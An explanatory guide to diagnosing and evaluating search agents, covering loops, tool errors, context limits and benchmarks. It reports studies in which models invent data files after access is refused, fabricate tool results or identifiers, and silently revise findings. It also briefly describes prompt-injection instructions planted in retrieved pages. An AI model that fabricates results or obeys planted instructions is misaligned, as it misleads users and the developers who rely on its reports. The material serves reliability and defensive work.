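In one trajectory, a link to the World Bank table that the agent needed appeared in the results of six searches, but the agent never opened it. It made 20 calls, five of which helped, and reached the limit without answering.

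Their training method uses GRPO, the algorithm described with Search-R1, but with a reward that depends on the calls as well as the answer:

R = V × [1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − u))]

u = (calls + repeated calls) / budget + (1 − share of the needed evidence found)

*V* is 1 for a correct answer. For a wrong answer, it is at most 0.3, depending on how much of the evidence the agent found. Because tanh runs from −1 to 1, the part in square brackets stays between 0.5 and 1.5. The reward for a wrong answer is therefore at most 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, which is below the minimum of 0.5 for a correct answer. The parameter γ sets how steeply the reward falls with extra calls.

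Suppose the library question has a budget of two calls, γ is 1, and the agent finds all the evidence and answers correctly. With two calls, *u* is 1 and the reward is 1. With four different calls, *u* is 2 and the reward is 0.62. If one of the four is an exact repeat, the repeat counts twice, so *u* is 2.5 and the reward drops to 0.55. Search-R1's reward would be 1 in all three cases.

CARE-PO sets each question's budget from a successful trajectory that a judge model has cut down to its essential steps, and keeps that budget fixed during training. An earlier method, OTC-PO, compares each attempt with the shortest correct one in its group, so the target keeps shrinking. When Ye and colleagues trained the 27B model with OTC-PO, its tool calls fell to 0.01 per attempt. To prevent this, CARE-PO also adds a known successful trajectory to each group of attempts.

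The prompt can include a "low" or "high" effort tag, and training makes each call more expensive under the low one. The results on GAIA's 165 validation questions were as follows:

| Model | Before training | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.5%, 8.27 calls | 31.9%, 5.01 calls | 31.9%, 7.60 calls |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.2%, 8.26 calls | 39.8%, 3.42 calls | 43.8%, 4.44 calls |
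| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.3%, 10.66 calls | 57.4%, 5.20 calls | 54.7%, 6.12 calls |

Much of the saving came from reducing loops. For the 9B model at low effort, 58% of the eliminated calls were repeats. The share of attempts that used all 20 permitted calls fell from 15.6% to 1.4%.

But 21% of the calls that disappeared had been necessary, and losing them lowered scores on easier questions. The 9B model's score on 2WikiMultihopQA fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and 70.4% at high effort. Most of those questions need only two steps, so there were fewer redundant calls to remove. Telling the model to make fewer calls didn't work either. Adding the low-effort tag to the untrained 9B model reduced calls by 1.25 per GAIA question but lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. Removing calls helps when they are redundant, but the number of calls doesn't show which ones are.

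### Loops with no limit in the code

Training the model does not fix a harness that can run forever. In *When Agents Do Not Stop* (July 2026), Hou, Wang and colleagues scanned the source code of 6,549 agent projects on GitHub for loops that could repeat without an effective limit. Their program reported 74, and a manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects.

That is only 0.7% of the projects, but the scan looked for faults visible in the code and probably missed some. The most common faults were missing limits on retries (17), repeated tool calls (16) and turns in conversations between agents (14).

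None of the 68 had a firm limit covering the whole repeated path. Many of the loops could end only if the model produced the right kind of output. One project kept calling the model as long as the model requested web searches. An assistant published by NVIDIA used a `while True` loop that added the message "Respond with a real output." whenever the model returned an empty reply. If the replies stayed empty, the loop would continue and the context would grow each time.

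The short textbook loop at the beginning has this fault too. Replacing it with a counted loop is easy:

```python
for round_number in range(MAX_ROUNDS):
    reply = ask_model(messages)
    if not reply.calls:
        return reply.text
    messages += run_calls(reply)
return ask_for_final_answer(messages)
```

Popular agent frameworks have settings for this, such as `max_iterations` in LangChain and `max_turns` in OpenAI's kit. But a limit in the wrong place doesn't help. If an agent is limited to ten turns and an outer loop restarts it whenever a checker rejects its answer, the restarts can continue forever. Retries inside `ask_model` need their own limit for the same reason. Hou and colleagues also had a general coding agent look for these faults. It found 50 of the 68 and also raised many false alarms.

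### Detecting a loop

A round limit guarantees that a run will end, but it may allow 15 useless calls first. A harness can catch most loops earlier by checking each call in four steps:

1. **Normalise the arguments.** Put them in a fixed order, fill in default values and remove extra spaces, so that differences in formatting don't hide a repeat. Keep quotation marks in queries, because they change what the search engine looks for.
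2. **Compare the call with earlier ones.** The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* turns each tool name and its arguments into a short code called a hash, and compares it with those of the last 20 calls. It catches an identical call within three repetitions.
3. **Look for cycles.** Check whether the latest calls repeat a sequence, such as search, open, search, open, with the same arguments each time.
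4. **Check whether the results changed.** If they did, the agent may be making progress. If they didn't, count the call as a repeat.

The second step needs a looser comparison to catch reworded queries. Ye and colleagues divide the number of words that two calls share by the number of different words in both. "Edith Marlowe architect died" and "Edith Marlowe architect died year" share four of five words, which gives 0.8. That is just enough to count as a near-duplicate if the results are also at least 0.9 alike. But "when did architect Edith Marlowe die" shares only three of seven words with the first query, or 0.43, and would pass as new. Comparing the lists of pages works better here, because all three queries may return the same pages.

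A harness that looks only at tool names can easily misjudge cycles. An agent that alternates between searching and opening pages may be researching normally. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) describes a more refined rule that labeled each call by its function, such as reading or editing, and raised an alarm when a sequence of labels occurred three times in a row. A judge model still considered 19 of the rule's 48 alarms false.

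*CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer, reduces false alarms with a second check. When its rules detect a possible loop, the system asks the model whether the next action would continue a loop. It doesn't show the model the rules' evidence, because that could influence the answer.

### Responding to a loop

The mildest response is a notice, such as "You have made this search three times and received the same pages." *RADAgent* (2026), an agent that runs software for genetic data, used such notices to make its model stop and summarise. The notices ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. In the other two, the agent continued until it reached its limit on calls.

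A harness can also block the call and return the earlier result. This avoids running the tool again, but it doesn't necessarily change what the model does next. *DeLoop* reports that when exact duplicates were blocked, Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block, and its success rate stayed at about 25%. The coding agent mentioned above lets a person decide whether to run the call. If the person allows it, the call runs once. Otherwise, the harness adds guidance to the conversation and the agent continues.

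Changing the tool can help when different queries keep returning the same results. *ITER* introduces a search tool that fetches 100 results, removes those it has returned before and shows the ten best of the rest. It lists earlier results separately so that the agent can still open them, which is important because 26.7% of the useful page visits in the paper's data were to pages from an earlier search. If the tool has failed altogether, the harness can disable it and offer another one.

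The last option is to end the run, ideally by asking for a final answer first, as described under stopping rules.

In a November 2026 experiment, Yang and colleagues tested how well notices work. Three models each tried to fix 90 software bugs, once without a notice and once with each of four kinds: a plain reminder, a reminder with fixed advice, a reminder formatted as JSON, and advice written by a second model. This produced 1,350 trajectories, 1,080 of them with notices.

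| Problem | Notices that correctly identified it | Followed by a useful change |
|---|---|---|
| Same call three times in a row | 164 | 20 (12%) |
| Cycle of actions | 29 | 19 (66%) |
| Long stretch of similar actions | 1,134 | 699 (62%) |
| Same error again with no attempt to fix it | 110 | 100 (91%) |

Identical calls were the hardest to prevent. The agents stopped repeating the call after 80 of the 164 notices, but in 60 of those 80 cases they later started another series of identical calls in the same task.

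The plain reminder had the highest overall rate of useful changes (68%), followed by fixed advice (59%), advice from a second model (56%) and JSON (53%), so there is little reason to use a second model to write the notice.

These rates come only from agents that received notices, and some of them would have changed course anyway. On three occasions in a smaller pilot, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same call twice in a row, then moved on without help. Yang and colleagues therefore waited for a third identical call before sending a notice in the main experiment.

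An agent that stops repeating itself may still not know how to solve the problem. Notices had almost no effect on whether the agents fixed the bugs. The agents succeeded in 101 of 270 attempts without notices and in 99 to 105 with them, depending on the kind of notice.

A badly timed notice can also interrupt a sensible recovery. In one pilot task, a testing program was missing. The agent without notices installed it, while the agent that received them tried to write code that didn't need it and installed it only after further failures. A harness should therefore send a notice only after the same error has come back and the agent has done nothing to fix it.

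## Errors, bad results and lost evidence

The agent with the missing testing program received an error message, but other calls return wrong results that look normal. Even when a result is correct, the model may still answer incorrectly because it contradicts the result or loses track of it thirty calls later.

### Visible errors

When a tool fails, the harness usually returns the error text as the tool result. Anthropic's format (`is_error`) and MCP (`isError`) also let it flag the result as a failure. The flag alone doesn't help much, since the right next step depends on what went wrong.

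| Error text | Sensible next step |
|---|---|
| "503: service unavailable" | Make the same call again |
| "`source` must be web or news" | Correct the argument and call again |
| "403: access token required" | Stop and tell the user |
| "File not found" | Depends on the task |

The second message is a good model for error text because it names the argument and the permitted values.

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested whether it also matters where in the conversation an error appears. Their experiments covered 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The main versions were these:

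| Version | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| Plain | Leaves the error in the tool result |
| Advice | Adds a sentence of advice to the tool result |
| Replacement | Deletes the failed call and its result, and describes the failure in the user's earlier message, with the same advice |
| Follow-up | Keeps the failed call and its result, and puts the same description and advice in a new user message after them |

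For a temporary fault, the advice was that retrying the same call should work. With the plain version, five of the first six models repeated the call in at most 37% of such cases, and one never did. When the harness moved the error into the user's message, those five almost always took the right step, even without the advice.

Deleting the failed call made Llama models keep calling tools after errors they couldn't fix. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of these cases with the plain version, 2% with the replacement and 100% with the follow-up. With the failed call deleted, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B stopped in none of 60 cases, even when the note ended "Do not call any tool again." For the other models, the replacement and the follow-up worked about equally well on average, so the follow-up is the safer default.

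The follow-up is far from a complete fix. At 30 points in real coding sessions, it raised the share of correct next steps by about 34 percentage points over the plain version, but only to 56% for one model and 58% for another.

The software also has to recognise the kind of error. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, Woo and colleagues' rules produced the right advice for only 29.8% of the visible errors. Success on tasks with such errors still rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. A harness with access to the exact kind of fault raised success by another 17 to 19 points, although it put its advice in the tool result. On a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet, the follow-up made no measurable difference.

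In a trajectory, poor recovery usually appears as an error followed by an unrelated call or a confident answer. The worst cases came from a coding agent whose data service refused access. Without the follow-up, Qwen3-8B wrote a results file in 33% of its runs and Qwen3-32B in 50%, and the models must have invented the data in those files. With the follow-up, both models made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. The sample is small, but the change is easy to try.

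### Hidden errors

Retrying a search is harmless, but retrying a payment may charge the customer twice. If a request times out, the agent can't tell whether the server carried it out before the connection failed.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) simulated this fault and three others. In the second, the action works, but a check immediately afterwards still shows the old data. In the third, the server completes only part of the action and may still report success. In the fourth, another program has changed the data since the agent last read it.

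Their remedy, published in August 2026, is a layer between the agent and its tools:

1. The layer sends each action with an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets the server recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice.
2. If the response is unclear, the layer waits and then reads the data to see whether the intended change is there.
3. If the change is there, the layer reports success. If it is missing, the layer sends the action once more with the same key.

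The check has to cover the whole intended change. An invoice record can exist without its amount, so checking only that the record exists would miss a half-finished action.

Gemini Flash-Lite carried out two office tasks, with 25 runs for each combination of task, fault level and method. The table compares an agent that simply retried with one that used the layer.

| Task | Faults | Task success | Runs with duplicate actions |
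|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer and send one welcome message | Low | 92% → 100% | 20% → 0% |
| | Medium | 84% → 100% | 44% → 16% |
| | High | 64% → 100% | 72% → 20% |
| Record an invoice | Low | 100% → 100% | 32% → 0% |
| | Medium | 96% → 96% | 52% → 16% |
| | High | 96% → 100% | 76% → 20% |

Success scores alone would have hidden most of the problem. When there were many faults, the simple agent recorded the invoice correctly in 96% of runs but made duplicate changes in 76%.

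The comparison somewhat overstates the layer's benefit, because the simple agent's prompt told it to retry without checking, and an agent without that instruction might have checked on its own. In a separate test of the customer task, the success rate was about 80% for checking without ever retrying, about 72% for checking and then retrying, and 58% for simple retrying. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the check, at least for this one model in a simulator.

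A question-answering agent rarely changes data, so its hidden errors are mostly empty, outdated or irrelevant results. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory agent, running on Qwen3-32B, that was asked about defects at a bonding station. The model made up a plausible identifier for the station, and the database returned zero rows. The agent reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a later test with 72 tool calls, the model made up 43% of the identifiers.

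This error is visible in the trajectory because the identifier appears in the call but not in the question or any earlier result. A tool can make the mistake less likely by returning "no station with this identifier" instead of an empty list.

A tool can also stop working without returning an error. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a file-search function that Qwen 3.6 27B had used successfully began to return empty lists. The model guessed that the file's name might have a different ending and kept calling the same function. Zhang and colleagues found that agents often keep querying a source even after judging it useless. In their study, disabling the tool after several useless results helped.

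Outdated text is harder to catch because it reads just like current text. For example, an old page might name a former head of the Sydney Opera House as the current one. If the tool result includes the page's date, the model can at least check how old the page is.

### Results that the model invents

Some agents report a tool result when no tool has run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 mostly older models for this, using simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The rate was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These rates are lower bounds because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a judge model found.

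Many failures come from the harness. In 469 runs with commercial models, no tool ran. In 462 of these, the model had written a call and a final answer in the same reply. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run without making the call, so the user received a temperature or appointment that the model had guessed.

A harness could fix this by stopping the model at the end of a call, as Search-R1's does, or by rejecting any answer that arrives together with a call. Gurram didn't test either change directly. However, Qwen2.5-14B issued calls in 61% of runs with the unmodified harness and in 93.5% with native function calling, so the interface affects how often the model issues calls.

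An invented result is easy to find afterwards, because the answer cites a value and the trajectory contains no tool result, but catching it automatically takes more care. Gurram tried withholding answers that contained a number absent from every tool result. Without this check, the GPT-4o-mini agent got 56% of all tasks wrong, but only 24% of the tasks whose answers the check withheld. Withholding answers at random would have worked better. The check performed badly partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as claims.

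Models also differ in what they do when the right tool is missing. In one case in *AgentAbstain* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash silently used an unsuitable substitute, while Claude Opus, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined.

### Wrong results that the model repeats

A tool can also return a real result for the wrong query. In the library example, this would be like asking for the architect's dates and getting the novelist's. Gurram's harness changed one argument in the agent's first call before running it, so that a request for the weather in London, for example, returned the weather in Manchester. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Where the calls ran without errors, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for an agent to notice the mismatch and call the tool again.

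In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers in search results for 418 factual questions. For a question about the German chancellor, the planted answer was a former chancellor, an invented name or the number 11. The rates below are averages across 14 models.

| Planted answer | Example | Share of runs in which the agent gave it |
|---|---|---|
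| Plausible | Olaf Scholz | 68.0% |
| Invented | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% |
| Unrelated | 11 | 12.6% |

When the models had answered a question correctly without search, they still switched to the plausible wrong answer 56.4% of the time. Without search, all 14 correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II after reading the altered results. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, which were tested on fewer questions, switched 33% to 40% of the time.

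Some of this trust is reasonable. A search is meant to replace outdated knowledge, and a model can't always tell whether its own answer is still current. Each question also had one fixed wrong answer, so another search would tend to confirm that answer.

Arithmetic is a fairer test because the right answer doesn't change. The models solved 85.3% of the problems unaided. When a code tool returned altered numbers, they repeated the wrong number on 33.5% of the problems they could solve. In a comparison using six of the models, they accepted 40.2% of the wrong numbers when the tool returned them and 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The two setups also differed in which tools the models had, so the source of the numbers may not explain the whole gap.

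The models often detected the problem. When two Qwen3 reasoning models gave the wrong number, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of runs for one model and 96% for the other, and it mentioned the correct value in 73% and 64%, respectively. Yet across the search and code tasks, the models warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that contained planted content. The figure was 1.5% without Muse Glimmer, which gave warnings unusually often.

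Yang and colleagues tried several prompts on six models. The table shows how often the models adopted planted content, and the last column gives search accuracy on unaltered results.

| Instruction | Search | Code tool | Accuracy with correct search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 40.2% | 94.2% |
| Compare the result with your own knowledge | 67.6% | 31.2% | 90.9% |
| Check conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% | 30.4% | 94.2% |
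| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 38.6% | 93.3% |

Asking for further checks is the best of these because it doesn't reduce accuracy when the search works, but the agents still repeated most of the planted search answers. Labeling results as low-reliability reduced adoption to 70.3%. Training helped little. The best result was a 4.7-point drop for Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy on correct results also fell by 1.7 points.

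A developer can't rely on the written reasoning to reveal these reversals. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) first had agents assess medical images, then gave them false findings. Agents that accepted a false finding almost never mentioned the disagreement. One agent described a diaphragm as normal, but after reading the false report, it described the same diaphragm as abnormal and cited the image as evidence. The second explanation looks sound on its own, so a developer can detect the change only with a record of the first assessment.

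Telling agents to distrust their tools would be too crude a remedy, because in mathematics models often trust their tools too little. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined more than 32,000 cases and found that the model's reasoning conflicted with the tool's output in 40% to 60% of the wrong answers. In over half of the conflicts, the model followed its own reasoning.

Retrieved pages can also contain instructions aimed at the agent, such as "ignore the question and recommend this product". These appear in the same context as the user's request, so the model may follow them. The harness should present retrieved text as material to read and require the user's approval before a web-browsing agent sends messages or spends money.

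### Long searches

Every result stays in the context unless the harness removes it. If each search returns ten pages of 10,000 characters, it adds about 25,000 tokens at four characters per token, and eight searches fill a 200,000-token context. Well before that, the relevant sentence may be among hundreds of irrelevant ones.

Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Lost in the Maze* using BrowseComp, a set of web questions that usually take many searches. In one, the agent has to find the birth name of someone who got a job as a coordinator in 2012, has a child born in the United States and released a first single between 2010 and 2015. The answer is the Kenyan actor Nicholas Munene Mutuma, but in the paper's example of a failed search, the agent settled early on Filipina actresses and kept looking for more of them.

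They compared four agents, all using OpenAI's o3, on 300 of these questions:

- Their version of ReAct put the text of all ten pages from each search into the context.
- Search-o1 summarised the pages first.
- Hugging Face's Open Deep Research had a manager agent that sent questions to a search agent.
- SLIM, their own design, showed only titles, addresses and short extracts. The model could then open a page and receive the passage closest to its query. After every 50 tool calls, the harness replaced the whole history with a summary.

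ReAct failed mostly because it ran out of context, and the harness then asked the model to answer without tools. ReAct scored 7.0%, while o3 without search scored 17.0%. Search-o1 failed mostly because it ran out of tool calls, and Open Deep Research often stopped too soon.

The paper's more detailed categories describe what went wrong along the way. The table uses settings with roughly similar costs.

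| Measure | ReAct | Search-o1 | Open Deep Research | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 7.0% | 48.3% | 20.0% | 56.0% |
| Confirmation bias: at least half the queries pursue one wrong candidate | 9.3% | 9.3% | 6.7% | 9.7% |
| Unfocused search: most queries are too general to narrow the options | 44.0% | 33.7% | 58.7% | 34.0% |
| Inefficient search: a search returns only pages already seen | 3.9% | 7.2% | 43.9% | 7.6% |
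| Ignored answer: the right answer appears in a result, but the agent doesn't use it | 0.7% | 26.0% | 1.7% | 30.7% |
| Abstention: the agent gives no answer | 1.0% | 4.3% | 32.3% | 27.7% |
| Hallucination: unsupported claims in wrong answers | 56.7% | 46.8% | 96.2% | 19.0% |

A judge model assigned most of these labels, and one trajectory can have several. Readers can spot unfocused search from the queries, which stay as broad as "debut single 2012" instead of adding details from earlier results. Cases where the model ignored the answer are harder to spot without knowing the correct answer.

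SLIM failed on 44% of the questions. The right answer had appeared in its results in about 70% of those failures (30.7% of all questions), so finding the page was often not the main difficulty. SLIM also abstained on 27.7% of all questions. Because both groups fall within the 44%, they must overlap on at least 14.4% of all questions, where SLIM abstained even though the answer was in its results.

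SLIM's clearest advantage is cost. It averaged 76 tool calls per question, compared with 306 for Search-o1. In three repeated runs, SLIM's accuracy lead shrank to 3.7 points (53.0% against 49.3%). With more calls, Search-o1 reached 55.7% in the main test, but at about twice SLIM's cost.

Yen and colleagues also compared summarising the history with discarding it, using the smaller GLM-4.7 Flash. The model scored 17.3% on BrowseComp with summarising and 14.0% with discarding. On three of the other four benchmarks, discarding scored about one point higher, so a summary seems to matter mainly when the agent has a long series of clues to remember.

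### Saving passages and starting afresh

A summary can leave out a detail or get it wrong. Tsymboi, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *T-Search*, take a different approach, in which the agent saves selected passages and then continues in a fresh context. T-Search finds evidence and leaves the answer to another model. It works in up to five stages:

1. The agent searches with a context of about 32,000 tokens. When the context is 75% full, the harness blocks further searches.
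2. After at least five searches, the agent can move to a new stage. It must save at least one passage and give a reason for each one it saves.
3. The agent lists which parts of the question it has covered and which remain open. It also writes a short summary and a goal for the next stage.
4. The harness starts a new context with the question, the saved passages and these notes. It drops all other results and the earlier reasoning.
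5. The agent can finish at any stage if it has covered more than half of the listed parts, and in the last stage it must finish. It returns a ranked list of up to ten passages.

The list of open parts and the written goal should help keep later queries focused. For example, if the agent has saved a passage naming Edith Marlowe as the library's architect, it can start the next stage with the goal of finding when she died.

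Across seven English and Russian benchmarks, T-Search found an average of 56.0% of the required evidence, and 61.3% when three runs were combined. The untrained version of the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, found 41.5% with the same harness. These comparisons show the value of the training and the extra runs, but not of the fresh contexts, which both versions of the model used.

When an agent restarts, it loses any information it didn't recognise as useful. Suppose that before the agent knows who designed the library, a search returns a notice that "E. Marlowe of Tarn House" died in 1943. The agent has no reason to save the notice, and by the time it learns that Marlowe was the architect, a restart has removed the notice from its context.

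T-Search reduces this risk by letting unsaved passages from earlier stages appear in later search results. But the agent still has to write a query that finds the notice again. Tsymboi and colleagues don't report how often the agent permanently loses useful passages.

The agent also loses its reasons for rejecting a candidate unless it puts them in the summary, so it may investigate the novelist a second time. In the *DeLoop* experiment, shortening the history nearly doubled the share of runs with repeated calls. The notes can also preserve a mistake, since the harness doesn't check whether the agent has covered the parts it lists as covered.

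Both kinds of loss are hard to see from the final context alone, so the harness should keep the full trajectory elsewhere. A developer can then compare what the agent found with what it saved. A tool for reopening old results would give the agent access to the same record.

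## Testing an agent and finding what went wrong

A trajectory shows what an agent did on one question. To learn whether the agent works in general, a developer needs many questions, several attempts at each, and a way to sort the failures. Public tests supply questions, but each test covers only part of what a search agent does.

### What the public tests measure

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard mainly measures whether a model writes the right calls. For a single request, it compares the function name and arguments with a list of accepted answers. For longer conversations, it runs the calls and checks whether they left the data, such as a set of files, in the correct state. Version 4 added questions that need several web searches. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, models do well at choosing a function for a single request, but much worse when they must keep track of earlier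 turns or decide whether to call a tool at all. The scores for those categories therefore matter more for a search agent than the overall score.

*tau-bench* (2024) tests agents on customer service. The agent has a written policy and tools for a shop's or airline's database, while a second model plays the customer and reveals details gradually. At the end, the software compares the database with the correct final state. A later version, tau²-bench, adds telephone support, where the simulated customer also has tools. Everything the agent needs is in the conversation, the policy or a small database, so the test is a poor measure of how well an agent finds facts on the web. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that under tau-bench's original scoring, an agent returning empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, because the right outcome in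 those tasks was to change nothing.

BrowseComp is the test closest to this subject. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find and easy to check. One question, partly reproduced in Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, describes a publication by details of its three authors, one of whom had been an assistant professor in West Bengal. When OpenAI released the test in 2025, people who tried the questions gave up on about 70% of them after two hours. But every question has an answer, so the test doesn't penalize an agent that never abstains. Few users also ask questions this contrived.

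### Scores in late 2026

The table shows the percentage of BrowseComp questions answered correctly. The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, R&D World (2026) and, for Claude Opus 5's team of ten agents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

| Model | One agent | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5 | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8 | 93.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 | not given |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0 | 93.3 |
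| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4 | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3 | 88.5 |

BrowseComp no longer separates the strongest models. First and third place differ by about 14 of 1,266 questions, or about one percentage point, and two equally good agents could easily differ by two points through chance. Adding agents made more difference than choosing among the top three models. A team of Claude Opus 4.8 agents scored slightly higher than a single Mythos 5 agent.

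These figures predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, but the index combines many abilities, so the ranking doesn't show which model searches better. The index also changes between versions. OpenAI's table gives GPT-6 Astra 61.2 points on version 4.1.1, while in November Artificial Analysis described GPT-6.2 Sol, with 57 points, as level with GPT-6 Astra.

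OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 both omit the Berkeley leaderboard and the tau-bench family. Models already had little room to improve on the telephone tasks of tau²-bench a year earlier, when OpenAI reported 98.7% for GPT-5.2. Both companies now use AutomationBench, which tests whether agents can complete business workflows. Its scores still differ widely between models. In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 31.4%, Claude Opus 5 26.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 18.1%, although the last two score almost the same on BrowseComp. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on what appears to be the same test.

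### Why one success rate is not enough

A user who asks an agent the same kind of question every day needs it to work every time. *tau-bench* introduced a measure for this, which Lambert describes as showing whether an agent succeeds "consistently rather than occasionally". The measure, *pass^k*, is the probability that all of *k* attempts at the same task succeed. If each attempt has a 90% chance and the attempts are independent, then

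pass^8 = 0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

so the agent gets through eight attempts without a failure only 43% of the time. A similar-looking measure, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@8 is almost exactly 100%.

The 43% assumes that every question is equally hard for the agent. Three agents with the same average can behave very differently:

| Agent's success on each question | Average | pass^8 | pass@8 |
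|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every question | 90% | 43% | 100% |
| 100% on half, 80% on the other half | 90% | 58% | 100% |
| 100% on nine in ten, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first agent can answer everything but is unreliable, so a second attempt or a vote among several attempts should help. Retrying won't help the third agent, which needs better sources or a stronger model. An average from one attempt per question can't distinguish them.

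Agents usually complete some tasks more reliably than others. In the original *tau-bench* experiments, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on average, and its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight attempts, was a little under 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%.

To estimate pass^k, a developer runs each question *n* times, counts the successes *c*, and calculates

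pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine of ten attempts at the library question. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten attempts, and nine of them leave out the failure, so the estimate is 9/45, or 20%. Putting 0.9 into the simpler formula would give 43%, which is too high on average because it treats a rate from ten attempts as exact. Estimates for single questions are rough, so the developer should average them over the whole set.

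A high pass^k doesn't show how an agent behaves when it fails. An agent that answers 80% of questions correctly and says it can't answer the rest is safer than one that answers 80% correctly and makes up answers to the rest. Wrong answers, abstentions and resource use, such as tokens per correct answer, therefore need separate figures.

### How the test conditions change a score

The harness alone can greatly change a model's score. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar games, with the test's default harness, and 99.9% with a harness that kept the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. The second setup was also cheaper, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

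The budget matters just as much for a search agent. Anthropic ran Opus 5 on BrowseComp with up to 10 million tokens per question and condensed the history whenever it reached 200,000 tokens. At the prices in *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026), 10 million input tokens cost $50, or $5 if they all come from the cache. A developer who allows a few cents per question probably won't get the same accuracy.

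OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, but the highest level isn't always the best. On a coding test that Franzen describes, Fable 5.2 scored lower at maximum effort, where it cost an average of $44.70 per task, than at the next setting down. Albayaydh and colleagues cite another leaderboard on which more reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs.

Changing an agent's search engine can affect its results as much as switching to a new model. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaced the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents and tested GPT-5 with two search methods. The model answered 55.9% of the questions with keyword search and 70.1% with a search model that matches text by meaning, which also led it to make fewer searches. A fixed collection also lets a developer repeat a test exactly, whereas web pages change between runs.

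Contamination can raise a score if the model saw the questions and answers in training, or if the agent finds them online during the test. Running the model without search helps reveal whether it saw them in training. To keep its agent from finding answers online, Anthropic blocked known sources of answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. It also had another model review every transcript, and it marked answers that came from such sources as wrong.

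Testing with new questions is a stronger check for contamination. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a security test, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have already been exposed to the software flaws in it. OpenAI therefore built a version from flaws found in the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the new flaws may have been harder to exploit. A search agent can be tested with questions about invented people and buildings in a private index. This avoids both kinds of contamination, though such an index is tidier than the web.

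During a test, some replies may come from a different model than the one being tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when safety filters flagged a prompt to Fable 5, Anthropic's apps sent it to Opus 4.8 instead, and Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. With the API, testers had to choose between allowing such a fallback and counting a refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures can halve a score. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model scored 22.90% on SRE Bench, a security-related test, with fallbacks allowed and 10.69% when tasks that used them counted as failures. Ordinary factual questions probably trigger far fewer refusals, but the harness should still log which model wrote each reply.

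### Can a model label the failures?

Reading hundreds of failed trajectories takes days, so developers often use a judge model to label them. Three studies from 2025 compared labels from judge models with labels from people.

The most encouraging result comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, which defined 14 kinds of failure in systems of several cooperating agents. The paper measured agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Human experts reached 0.88 with one another, and OpenAI's o1, acting as a judge, reached 0.77 with the experts when its prompt included examples. It agreed with 94% of their individual decisions, but most kinds of failure are absent from most trajectories, so a judge can score well on that measure by answering "no". It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked.

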